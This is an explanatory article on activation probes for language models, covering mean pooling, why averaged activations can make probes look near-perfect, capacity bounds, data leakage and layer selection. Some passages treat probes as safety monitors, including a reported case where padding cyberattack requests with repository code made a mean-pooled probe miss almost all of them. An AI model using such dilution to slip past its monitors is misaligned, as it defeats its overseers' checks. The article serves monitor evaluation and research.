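# How averaging token activations can make a probe look perfect, and how to tell when the result is an artefact

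## Probes, tokens and pooling

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and predicts some property of the text the network is processing, such as whether a statement is true or a request is dangerous. Researchers train probes to find out what information a language model holds at a given point. Engineers also use them as monitors because they need little compute. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that probes use about a million times less compute than a separate monitoring model.

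Most properties of interest belong to a whole text, but a language model produces a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or word fragment). Classifying the whole text requires combining these lists, often by averaging them. Probes trained on such averages often separate two classes of text almost perfectly, even where a probe on single tokens does poorly. The near-perfect score may reflect something the model has computed about the texts. It may also come from the averaging itself, from having few texts and many numbers per text, or from differences in vocabulary, length and formatting that anyone could find without using the model's activations.

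### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a fixed-length list of numbers, a vector called its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically between 12 and 96 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token's vector separately. In models that generate text from left to right, a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where the vector for "it" may carry aspects of both the chicken and the road because the word that would show which one is meant has not yet appeared.

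Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. For one token:

activation at layer L = embedding + what layer 1 added + … + what layer L added

"Activation" here means this running total, the vector a network holds for one token at one layer. Layer 0 is the embedding alone, before attention or any other computation, so a given token has the same layer-0 vector in every text, except for any information about its position.

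Elhage and colleagues point out that because each layer adds to the residual stream, information stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. An activation from the middle of the network can therefore still carry the identity of its own token, and a probe that succeeds at layer 30 may be detecting that identity rather than anything the earlier layers computed. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that what each layer adds depends non-linearly on everything below it, so an activation is a sum of contributions but not a linear function of the embeddings.

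### Training and scoring a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. Training changes only w and b, not the language model. Geometrically, w is a direction, the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies, and the points with a score of zero form a flat boundary. Two sets of vectors are linearly separable if some choice of w and b gives every vector in one set a positive score and every vector in the other a negative score.

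*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares two ways to choose w. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until the boundary fits the labelled examples, with a penalty on large weights. The difference-of-means method subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other and uses the result as the direction, with no further fitting.

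Whichever method they use, researchers keep some examples out of training and test on those. Bajwa and Poesio train on 80 percent of the examples and hold out 20 percent. The research group EleutherAI uses the same split and also tunes the penalty by cross-validation within the training portion. With enough dimensions, a probe can separate almost any training set, so its success there may not extend to other vectors. Success on held-out texts is stronger evidence because it shows that the direction also works on new examples. But if those examples come from the same source as the training data, any accidental difference between the classes in that source carries over too. Bajwa and Poesio therefore base their conclusions on test sets that differ from the training data in format or subject.

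The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes it as how often you would win a bet that the positive example has the higher score. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5. At 1.0, every positive example scores above every negative one, so the probe's direction separates the test set without error. The AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so unlike accuracy it doesn't require a threshold. Its value also depends on what counts as an example, and for text the obvious choices are a single token or the whole text.

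### From many tokens to one prediction

A text of n tokens gives n activations at any one layer, h₁ to hₙ. Pooling combines them into a single vector. The two simplest rules are

mean = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

sum = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

A pooled probe is a linear probe trained on one vector per text, which is the mean of the text's token activations unless another pooling rule is named. The sum of the activations is n times the mean, where n is the number of tokens, so it depends directly on text length.

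Some authors describe mean pooling the other way round. Bajwa and Poesio score every token and then average the scores. For a linear probe with given weights the two procedures return the same number:

w·(h₁ + … + hₙ)/n + b = [(w·h₁ + b) + … + (w·hₙ + b)] / n

Every mean-pooled probe thus also assigns a score to each token, and one can colour a text by those scores to see which tokens contribute most to its overall score. The average of the token scores no longer equals the score of the averaged vector if one converts the token scores to probabilities before averaging, because that conversion is nonlinear. The equality also applies only to using a trained probe, since fitting w to averaged vectors generally produces different weights from fitting it to single tokens.

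Last-token pooling keeps hₙ and discards the rest. Because the last token can attend to all earlier ones, hₙ can hold information from anywhere in the text, but only what the network has moved there. "Max pooling" refers to two different procedures. McKenzie and colleagues take the highest token score. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) and *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) instead take the largest value in each dimension across all tokens, so the resulting vector may not resemble the activations of any token in the text.

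The remaining rule learns how much each token should count. A trained vector q gives every token a relevance value q·hᵢ, a softmax function turns those values into positive weights that add up to one, and the probe classifies the weighted average

a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

where a₁ to aₙ are the weights. This is an attention probe. If q is zero, all the weights are equal and the rule is the mean again. EleutherAI uses several such sets of weights side by side and adds a term for position, which makes last-token pooling a limiting case as well.

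All of these rules also require choosing which tokens to pool. In the deception data that Bajwa and Poesio use, an instruction tells the model to be honest or deceptive, and the model's reply follows. They pool only the reply tokens (7 of 56 in their printed example) because the instruction explicitly contains the label.

### Three probes with one name

The obvious thing to compare a pooled probe with is a "token-level probe", but researchers attach that name to at least three designs.

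One design gives every token a copy of its text's label, called an inherited label. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes classifiers that stop a model from giving harmful answers, presents this as the simplest approach, with the probe predicting the whole exchange's label at every token. The word "the" is then labelled harmful or harmless depending on the answer it appears in. No probe on layer 0 can get both cases right, because the two vectors are identical apart from position. At later layers the vector for "the" contains some information about the context, so the task becomes possible, but a low score on tokens with inherited labels is still partly due to labels that were never true of single tokens.

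Annotated labels mark whether each token shows the property. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had a language model with web search check the names, dates and citations in long answers, and gave each token the label of the item it belonged to. Tokens outside any item counted as negative. Such labels are expensive and imperfect. A human annotator agreed with the automatic ones in 84 percent of 50 cases. Tokens also still inherit the label of their span. The researchers note that in "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong, yet every token is labelled "fabricated". They therefore trained partly on the highest-scoring token in each span.

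A fixed-position probe takes one token from the same position in each text. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) trains probes on small arithmetic models at the "=" sign, where the model must already have the information it needs to begin the answer. A last-token probe is also a fixed-position probe. Fixed-position probes use single-token activations, but they have exactly one example per text, so their scores are comparable with a pooled probe's in a way that the other two designs' scores are not.

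| Probe | Training examples | Label | Unit of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | one combined vector per text | the text's | text |
| Token-level, inherited labels | every token | copied from the text | token, or text once the scores are combined |
| Token-level, annotated labels | every token | the token's own | token, or a marked span |
| Fixed-position | one token per text | the text's | text |

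For a hundred texts of two hundred tokens each, a pooled probe produces a hundred scores and a probe on every token produces twenty thousand. AUROCs computed over these two sets of scores measure success at different tasks. Obeso and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.87 for a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B, but this measures success at a third task, because they score each name or date by the highest score among its tokens.

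### The puzzle in four short notes

Suppose a linear probe is to tell complaints from thank-you notes. Four held-out notes have three tokens each, and the probe gives them these (invented) scores:

| Note | Token scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint A | 6, −4, 1 | 1 |
| Complaint B | 3, −2, 5 | 2 |
| Thank-you A | 4, −7, 0 | −1 |
| Thank-you B | 2, −3, −5 | −2 |

The probe has an AUROC of 0.72 on individual tokens, because the complaint token has the higher score in 26 of the 36 possible pairs of a complaint token and a thank-you token. No threshold classifies more than eight of the twelve tokens correctly. The AUROC rises to 1.0 when the probe is scored on notes, because both complaints have higher means than both thank-you notes. Any threshold between −1 and 1 then classifies all four notes correctly.

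The two numbers come from the same weights and the same activations, and differ only in the unit being scored. In published comparisons they often come from separately trained probes, which adds a further difference. Someone who saw only the 0.72 would conclude that the model represents the distinction weakly, while someone who saw only the 1.0 might conclude that it represents complaints cleanly and reliably.

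### Readable, computed, used

People draw three conclusions of increasing strength from a high probe score, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the label is readable, meaning that a linear probe can recover it from the activations of texts the probe was not trained on. A held-out score well above chance directly supports this claim for the kind of text in the test set. Several recent papers deliberately claim no more than this. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), for example, treats probe accuracy only as a measure of decodability and makes no causal claim.

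A stronger conclusion is that the model's layers computed the label, rather than just passing along words from which the probe could compute it. For example, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Neel Nanda and others on a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes that sorted discs into black and white reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but probes that sorted them into "mine" and "yours" reached 99 percent. Discs change colour during play, so who owns a square depends on the order of the moves. A tally of the moves shows which squares are occupied, but not who owns them. A probe for occupied squares could therefore succeed without any computation by the network, while 99 percent accuracy on ownership is hard to explain unless the network has tracked the game.

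Most text labels don't allow such a clean argument. In the deception data, for example, the reply is word for word the same under the honest and deceptive instructions. Any difference between the two sets of reply activations must therefore come through attention to the earlier text, so a successful probe has found something beyond the words of the reply. However, attention may have carried forward little more than the word "deceptive".

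The strongest conclusion is that the model uses the information, so that changing it would change the output. A probe score can't establish this, because a probe only reads activations. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested it by intervention in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took a probe for true and false statements on the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into thousands of separate features. They ranked those features once by alignment with the probe's direction and once by how strongly the model's True/False answer responded to them. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. Deleting shared features flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting an equally large set of features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe flipped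 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped 1 percent.

The gap shrank to 12.2 against 8.5 percent when they ranked the features on half the statements and tested on the other half. So the features that only the probe favoured do have some effect, and the result covers only one probe on one model. Other work is consistent with it, though. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds that category relations are linearly readable in all four models it tests, but that the directions it identifies only weakly control the output of one of them, Qwen3 14B.

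Conversely, a poor probe score on single tokens does not prove that the model makes no use of them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors for image patches containing the objects influence the final count, even though a probe can barely read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe can easily read the count from the vectors for those same patches, but altering these vectors no longer affects the answer.

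## Why averages separate when single tokens overlap

The token activations from the invented complaints and thank-you notes overlapped, but the averages for each text separated perfectly. This follows from what averaging does to any set of vectors and doesn't depend on anything about language. The size of the effect depends on how many tokens a text has, how much noise those tokens share, and whether most of them or only a few carry the signal.

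### Separable tokens give separable averages, but not the reverse

Suppose a flat boundary has every token of every positive text on one side and every token of every negative text on the other. Then w·hᵢ + b is positive for each token of a positive text, so the average of these scores is also positive. That average equals the probe's score on the text's mean activation, so the mean activation is on the positive side too. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the negative texts. Geometrically, each side of the boundary is a half-space, which is convex, meaning that any average of points inside it also lies inside it.

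The proof also holds for weighted averages whose weights are positive and add up to one, as in an attention probe, but not for sums. For example, if each token is represented by a single number, 1.5 in positive texts and 0.5 in negative ones, a boundary at 1 separates the tokens perfectly. But a negative text of ten tokens sums to 5, while a positive text of two tokens sums to only 3.

The averages can be separable even when the tokens are not. Suppose a positive text has the token values 0 and 2, and a negative text has the values 0 and −2. The averages are 1 and −1, so any threshold between them separates the two texts. No boundary of any shape separates the tokens, because the value 0 occurs in both texts. This is common in real texts at layer 0, where one word that occurs in both classes can make the tokens inseparable while the averages may still separate.

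Averaging can thus make classes linearly separable even when their individual tokens are not, so a perfect probe on the averages doesn't show whether a linear probe could separate the tokens. Averaging never makes linearly separable classes inseparable, so if no linear probe separates the averages perfectly, none separates the tokens perfectly either.

### Averaging scores and averaging vectors

The proof relied on the earlier result that a linear probe's score on the mean activation equals the mean of its scores on the individual tokens. This is still true if we subtract a fixed vector from every activation or divide each dimension by a fixed number, because both operations change every token's activation in the same way.

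Scaling each activation to unit length breaks the equality between a linear probe's mean token score and its score on the mean activation, because the divisor differs from token to token. Suppose two tokens have activations (4, 3) and (−1, 0), and a probe reads only the first number. Without scaling, the token scores are 4 and −1, with a mean of 1.5, and the mean vector (1.5, 1.5) also scores 1.5. After scaling to unit length, the token scores are 0.8 and −1, with a mean of −0.1, but the mean vector scaled in the same way scores 0.71, so the two results have opposite signs.

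Some probes have this scaling built in. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes a cosine probe, which scores a text by the cosine similarity between its pooled vector and the average positive example, minus the cosine similarity between its pooled vector and the average negative example. This equals a linear score divided by the length of the pooled vector. The division keeps the sign of the linear score but can change how the texts rank, and therefore the AUROC.

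Activation lengths vary enough for this to matter. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) note in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* that a few tokens, including the first token of every text, have activations ten to a hundred times longer than those of any other token. In the plain average of a hundred-token text, one such token can count for as much as all the others together, whereas scaling all activations to the same length first reduces its share to one hundredth.

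### How averaging cancels noise

Convexity shows that averages can separate where tokens do not, but not how often to expect it. For that one needs a model of the scores. Suppose each token's score along the probe direction is the average for its class plus noise. The two class averages differ by δ, and the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for each token. The separation of single tokens, measured in standard deviations, is

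d′ = δ/σ

Averaging T tokens leaves the difference between the classes at δ. The variance of the average is Tσ²/T², or σ²/T, so its standard deviation is σ/√T. For averages, then,

d′ = √T · δ/σ

To turn d′ into an AUROC, draw one positive and one negative example. The difference between their scores has a mean of d′ standard deviations and a variance of 2, in the same units, so the positive example scores higher with probability

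AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If d′ is 0.3 for single tokens, the AUROC is 0.58, which most researchers would regard as close to failure. For averages of 100 tokens, d′ is 3 and the AUROC is 0.98. At 200 tokens the AUROC is 0.999, and a test set with twenty texts in each class would often show no errors. The AUROC rises because the probe has more measurements to average, not because the network represents the property more clearly in longer texts.

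In this model every position carries the same weak signal, so the √T gain does not require different tokens to carry different pieces of the evidence. When they do, pooling can recover signal that no single position retains, which is how Sarfati and colleagues describe it.

### Noise that a whole text shares

Independent noise is a generous assumption. The tokens of one text have a topic, an author and a style in common, so if one token scores too high for its class, the others probably do too. Let ρ be the correlation between the noise of any two tokens in the same text. One can then split the noise into a part common to the whole text, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to each token, with variance (1−ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks only the token-specific part:

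variance of the average = ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/T = σ² · (1 + (T−1)ρ)/T

With independent noise the variance would be σ²/T. The T tokens are therefore worth only

T / (1 + (T−1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, a hundred tokens count as about 17, d′ rises from 0.3 to 1.23 instead of 3, and the AUROC is 0.81. Longer texts barely help, because the effective number of tokens can never exceed 1/ρ, here 20. The table gives the AUROC of averages when d′ for single tokens is 0.3.

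| Tokens per text | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The first row is constant because the token AUROC compares tokens from different texts, so correlation within a text does not affect it. A token AUROC of 0.58 can therefore occur with a pooled AUROC of either 0.98 or 0.68.

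Statisticians call the correction 1 + (T−1)ρ the design effect and use it when averaging related measurements. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to safety benchmarks whose prompts come from a few templates. The correction also bears on a puzzle in neuroscience, where single neurons often detect a faint stimulus as well as the whole animal does, although pooling many noisy neurons should do much better. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* cites correlated noise as one explanation.

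Nobody in this literature seems to have measured ρ in a language model exactly as the formula defines it, as the correlation of the noise along the probe's own direction among texts of one class. Several related measurements show that token activations are far from independent. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) approximated each token's activation as a combination of the activations before it, and 500 tokens of context accounted for up to 80 percent of its variance. This is not an estimate of ρ, since 500 vectors would reproduce part of an unrelated vector by chance.

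Cagnetta and Acevedo measured how the average similarity between the activations of two tokens in the same text changes with the distance between them, in five language models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters. The similarity fades within a few tokens in the earliest layers, but in the deepest layers it levels off above zero and stays there across the whole text.

If correlations fade with distance, tokens far apart are nearly independent, so the effective number of tokens is a fixed fraction of T and keeps growing with the length of the text. A constant correlation ρ across the whole text caps that number at 1/ρ. Cagnetta and Acevedo confirmed that the persistent correlation is constant by shuffling the tokens of each text, which removed the decay but not the persistent correlation. Subtracting each text's mean activation then removed that too. The persistent correlation also grows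 with depth, so if the probe's direction follows the same pattern, averaging should cancel less noise in late layers than in early ones.

Even an untrained network has some of this correlation. In a small transformer with random weights, Cagnetta and Acevedo found a similarity of 0.013 in the first layer and 0.066 in the fourth, regardless of the distance between tokens. Untrained attention spreads almost evenly over the preceding tokens, so it adds nearly the same average to every position. The ρ of 0.05 in the worked example falls between these two figures, but they describe whole activation vectors, and the correlation along one direction could be much higher or lower. Part of the correlation may also be signal, since a text's mean activation can contain information that matters throughout the text, including the label.

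*Don't Ask* (2026) does measure correlation along the directions of actual probes. It compares a probe's score at a single token in the response header with the probe's average score over the response, and finds a median correlation of 0.37 across 32 combinations of model and concept. If every pair of tokens had the same correlation ρ, the correlation between one token and a long average would approach √ρ, so ρ would be about 0.14. With that ρ and a per-token d′ of 0.3, averaging a hundred tokens would give an AUROC of 0.71. This ρ probably overstates the correlation in the noise, because some of the measured correlation comes from the state the probe is supposed to detect.

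### When one token carries the signal

So far every token has had the same small shift. Now suppose that one token in a hundred has a shift of 3σ and the other 99 have none. A probe on that one token has d′ = 3 and an AUROC of 0.98. Averaging all 100 tokens shrinks the shift to 0.03σ but the noise only to 0.1σ, so d′ falls to 0.3 and the AUROC to 0.58, the reverse of the earlier example. With ρ = 0.05, the AUROC falls to 0.53.

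More generally, if k of T tokens carry the shift and the noise is independent, averaging multiplies the d′ of a single decisive token by k/√T. In a text of 100 tokens, at least eleven must carry the shift for the average to separate the classes better than one decisive token does. This is consistent with the convexity argument, which requires every token to lie on the correct side of the boundary. Here, 99 tokens in each positive text look just like tokens from negative texts.

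In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report an extreme version of this with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.69 percent of attacks in short prompts, but 99.13 percent when they placed the attack requests before, after or among the contents of whole code repositories. Some of that increase comes from the threshold, which they had set on short prompts. Padding pulls the average towards the score of ordinary code, so an attack could still score slightly above harmless prompts of the same length and yet fall below the threshold. An AUROC on the long prompts alone might therefore look better, but the miss rate matters more for a monitor with a fixed threshold.

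Irrelevant tokens can hide the difference between groups in much shorter texts. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses averaged activations to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. Averaging over the response works about as well as taking the last token or the maximum, but averaging over the prompt and the response together makes the two groups indistinguishable. The prompt tokens add variation between prompts but no information about which response people preferred.

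So whether averaging helps depends on the dataset. EleutherAI finds that mean probes generally beat last-token probes on the MOSAIC datasets but lose to them on the Neurons-In-A-Haystack datasets. Probes that give more weight to the highest-scoring tokens work better when the signal is sparse.

### True and false answers in a small model

Heimersheim (2025), in *Try training token-level probes*, compared several ways of training a probe on the same kind of text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote roughly 500 questions, each with a true and a false answer, such as "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is Paris" and the same sentence ending in "London". Heimersheim took activations from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and trained separate logistic regression probes on the mean activation of each text, on its last token, and on all its tokens, with each token given the label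 of its text.

The mean and last-token probes did about equally well, and the probe with inherited labels did badly. Heimersheim had expected this because the early tokens contain no information about whether the answer will be false. The tokens before "Paris" or "London" produce identical activations in both versions, so no probe can match the inherited labels on those tokens.

Cancelling noise can't explain why the last-token probe succeeds, since it uses only one token per text. Attention may have brought the evidence to that position, and in examples like the one about Paris, the decisive word is at or near the end anyway. The two probes may also perform equally well only on data similar to their training data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers are reliable. They found that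 combining the response tokens works better than using a single token when the test data differ from the training data, but that such design choices often make little difference when the test and training data are alike.

For the last design, Heimersheim had Claude 3.5 Haiku mark the tokens that made each false answer false, and discarded the cases where it skipped tokens or marked none. That left labels for about a hundred question-answer pairs. On held-out answers, the probe trained on these labels mostly gave high scores only to the false word, though it sometimes failed on names that spanned several tokens and sometimes reacted to numbers. The mean probe's token scores were much less specific and didn't reliably pick out the false word. Its highest-scoring token was the same in the true and false versions of an answer.

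Heimersheim then used the token scores to classify whole statements, the task the mean probe was trained on. The annotated-token probe did better than the mean probe, despite training on 114 statements rather than more than 600. This would be expected if a single word decides each answer, because the annotations mark where the signal is and averaging dilutes it.

The result is suggestive at best. The two probes used different splits of the data into training and test sets, so the annotated-token probe may have happened to get easier test statements, as Heimersheim points out. He also used test performance to choose how strongly to penalize large weights, and a quick trial on statements in another format went mostly badly. Annotated labels have since worked better at a larger scale. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on names, dates and citations checked against the web, and report that these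 probes also detect wrong answers in mathematical reasoning.

### Comparing like with like

A pooled AUROC of 0.98 on held-out data is good evidence that the probe can sort texts from the same source, and that may be all a user needs. It does not show what the probe is detecting. The derivation assumes a small average shift δ between the classes, which can come from a concept the model has computed or from a difference in how often certain words occur.

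A pooled probe can outperform a token-level probe even if the model also represents the property at individual tokens. A fair comparison averages the token-level probe's scores over each text before computing the AUROC on texts. In the invented notes, this step alone accounted for the whole rise in the AUROC.

If the pooled probe still does better, that may be because training on averages favours a different direction. Suppose an activation has two useful dimensions, each with noise of standard deviation σ. In dimension A, the classes differ by 0.3σ and the noise is independent from token to token. In dimension B, they differ by 0.4σ, but the noise in any two tokens from the same text has a correlation of 0.5. A probe trained on single tokens gives more weight to B, where the classes differ more. A probe trained on averages of a hundred tokens relies almost entirely on A, because averaging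 removes 99% of the noise variance in A but only about half of it in B.

With ideal training, the token-level probe has an AUROC of 0.64 on tokens. Averaging its scores over each text raises this to 0.73, and the pooled probe reaches 0.98. The first increase comes from scoring texts instead of tokens, and the second comes from using a better direction for classifying texts. The second increase requires only a weak signal in A that is present in every token.

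## Few texts in many dimensions

Cancelling noise helps only if the classes differ at least slightly. But a pooled probe can separate its training texts perfectly even when the classes do not differ at all, because pooling leaves so few examples relative to the number of dimensions. Five hundred texts of 200 tokens each have 100,000 token activations but only 500 averages. Each average still has as many dimensions as a single activation, which is 4,096 in many models with about 8 billion parameters.

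### Counting the labellings a boundary can separate

Suppose each of N points in d dimensions is labelled by a coin toss. There are 2^N possible labellings, and *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) counts those in which a flat boundary through the origin can separate the two classes. The result became known as Cover's theorem after a journal version appeared in 1965. It assumes that the points are in general position, so any d or fewer of them are linearly independent.

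Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves it by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points stays separable for at least one label of the new point. Both labels work if some separating boundary passes through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that allow both is the count for the same points in d − 1 dimensions. With S(N, d) for the number of separable labellings,

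S(N+1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d−1)

A single point can have either label, so S(1, d) = 2. Repeating the step from there and dividing by 2^N gives the probability that a random labelling is separable:

P = 2^(1−N) · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1. This is also the probability of fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If N is at most d, there are too few tosses to get d heads, so P is 1 and every labelling is separable. At N = 2d there are 2d − 1 tosses, and fewer than d heads is exactly as likely as fewer than d tails, so P is one half. The constant b in a probe's score lets the boundary miss the origin, which counts as one extra dimension.

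With 4,096 dimensions and a constant, a probe can therefore separate any labelling of up to 4,097 averages, and half of all labellings of 8,194 averages. Five hundred averages are far below the first limit. For 100,000 unrelated points, the chance that a probe can separate a random labelling equals the chance of getting fewer than 4,097 heads in 99,999 fair coin tosses, which would be about 290 standard deviations below the expected number of heads.

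Real activations may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that data with low-dimensional structure usually aren't, and that capacity then depends on how many dimensions the data span. If all the averages lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, for example, the capacity would be about 200 texts. Averages of different texts rarely lie exactly in such a small subspace, but they may vary so little in most dimensions that a probe would need very large weights to separate them there. Logistic regression usually penalises large weights, so a pooled probe can make a few training errors even when a perfect boundary exists.

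The figure for 100,000 points doesn't describe a real token-level probe either, because the 200 tokens of a text share one inherited label and have similar activations. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2019) extends Cover's count to groups of points that must share a label, assuming that the groups have random positions. In 4,096 dimensions, its formula would give a capacity of about 41 texts if the activations of each text's 200 tokens were at right angles to one another, and 8,192 texts if they were identical, the same as for averages without a constant. Five hundred texts is between these extremes, so whether a probe can fit all their tokens depends on how similar the activations within each text are.

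### What the count explains

The number of dimensions alone can explain a perfect score on the training texts. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) notes that a probe will fit its 100 prompts, each represented by 8,192 numbers, whether or not there is any signal.

The same goes for plots that show two classes clearly separated along a probe's direction. If the 500 averages are linearly independent, then for any set of labels, even random ones, there is a direction w with w·h = 1 for every positive text and w·h = −1 for every negative one. Plotted along w, the training texts form two tight clusters. A plot made without using the labels, such as one along the directions in which the averages vary most, can't produce clusters this way.

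A high score on new texts, unlike a high training score, means that the probe has found some difference between the classes, provided the test texts are really new and nobody used them to choose the probe. Cover shows that when there are no more training points than dimensions, some of the boundaries that fit the training set put any given new point on one side and some put it on the other. If the labels are random, a probe can then only guess. Cover deliberately leaves out what he calls "bunching according to category", and 37steps' *curse of dimensionality* objects to the whole approach because real labellings are not all equally probable. Real classes do bunch, so a probe trained on 500 averages can work on new texts.

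### Test texts that are not new

Splitting a dataset by token puts some tokens of a text in the training set and others in the test set. These tokens share a topic, a context and a label inherited from the text, so a probe can succeed by recognising the text. Keeping all tokens of a text in the same set prevents this.

Pooled probes have one vector per text, but related texts cause the same problem. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) trains classifiers to judge whether answers are harmful, using answers from up to 16 models to each question. A random split would let a classifier learn which questions tend to produce harmful answers, so the researchers keep all answers to a question together. *Gate AI* (2026) also groups near-duplicates, which it finds by comparing five-character fragments, and estimates the leak from the drop in score after grouping.

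A leak can also lower the score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. A random split often puts one text from a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, and the probe then gives the test text the same label as the training text, which is wrong. Held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance, and rose to 0.56 when the researchers kept both texts of each pair in the same set.

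Having related texts in both the training and test sets does not always inflate a probe's score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports near-perfect detection of corrupted reasoning in five models, and keeping all variants of a problem in the same split changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003. Grouping takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) groups related texts by default and treats any near-perfect probe score as a sign of leakage until further checks rule it out.

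### Choosing the best layer

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the best one. If they choose it by its test score, chance inflates the score they report. On a test set of 20 positive and 20 negative texts, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The best of 32 independent useless probes would average 0.69. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real inflation is smaller.

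*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows how much picking the best layer can inflate a score. Its probes predict whether a model answers medical questions correctly. With shuffled training labels, the mean AUROC over all layers was 0.488, but the best layers averaged about 0.56 and one reached 0.622. The probes trained on the real labels scored 0.71 to 0.77, so they did find some signal. Still, the fair comparison for a best-layer score is the best-layer score with shuffled labels, which is above 0.5.

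*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) pools over response tokens and openly reports the maximum over layers without a separate test set. *PRISM* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing the layer on validation data rather than the final test data.

### How little 48 out of 48 proves

Even a clean test may be too small. If a probe's true error rate is e, the chance that it classifies 48 independent texts correctly is (1 − e)^48. This chance is about 5 percent when e is 0.06, so a perfect score on 48 texts is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a monitor that checks 10,000 texts a day would make about 600 mistakes a day. Lowering the upper limit to 1 percent requires 299 texts classified without an error, and lowering it to 0.1 percent requires 2,995.

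An AUROC of 1.0 on the same test is hardly more reassuring, because the 576 correctly ordered pairs come from only 48 texts, 24 positive and 24 negative. If those texts follow 12 templates, and the probe always gets the texts from a given template all right or all wrong, the test has only 12 independent results and the limit rises to 22 percent.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A separate worry is that the probe, rather than the network, has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For comparison they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. Each occurrence of a word has the same random tag, whatever the context. A probe can therefore do well on new sentences,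 but only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally good at the real task, but the one with a hidden layer is much better at memorising, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe got 71 percent right when the labels were assigned to words at random.

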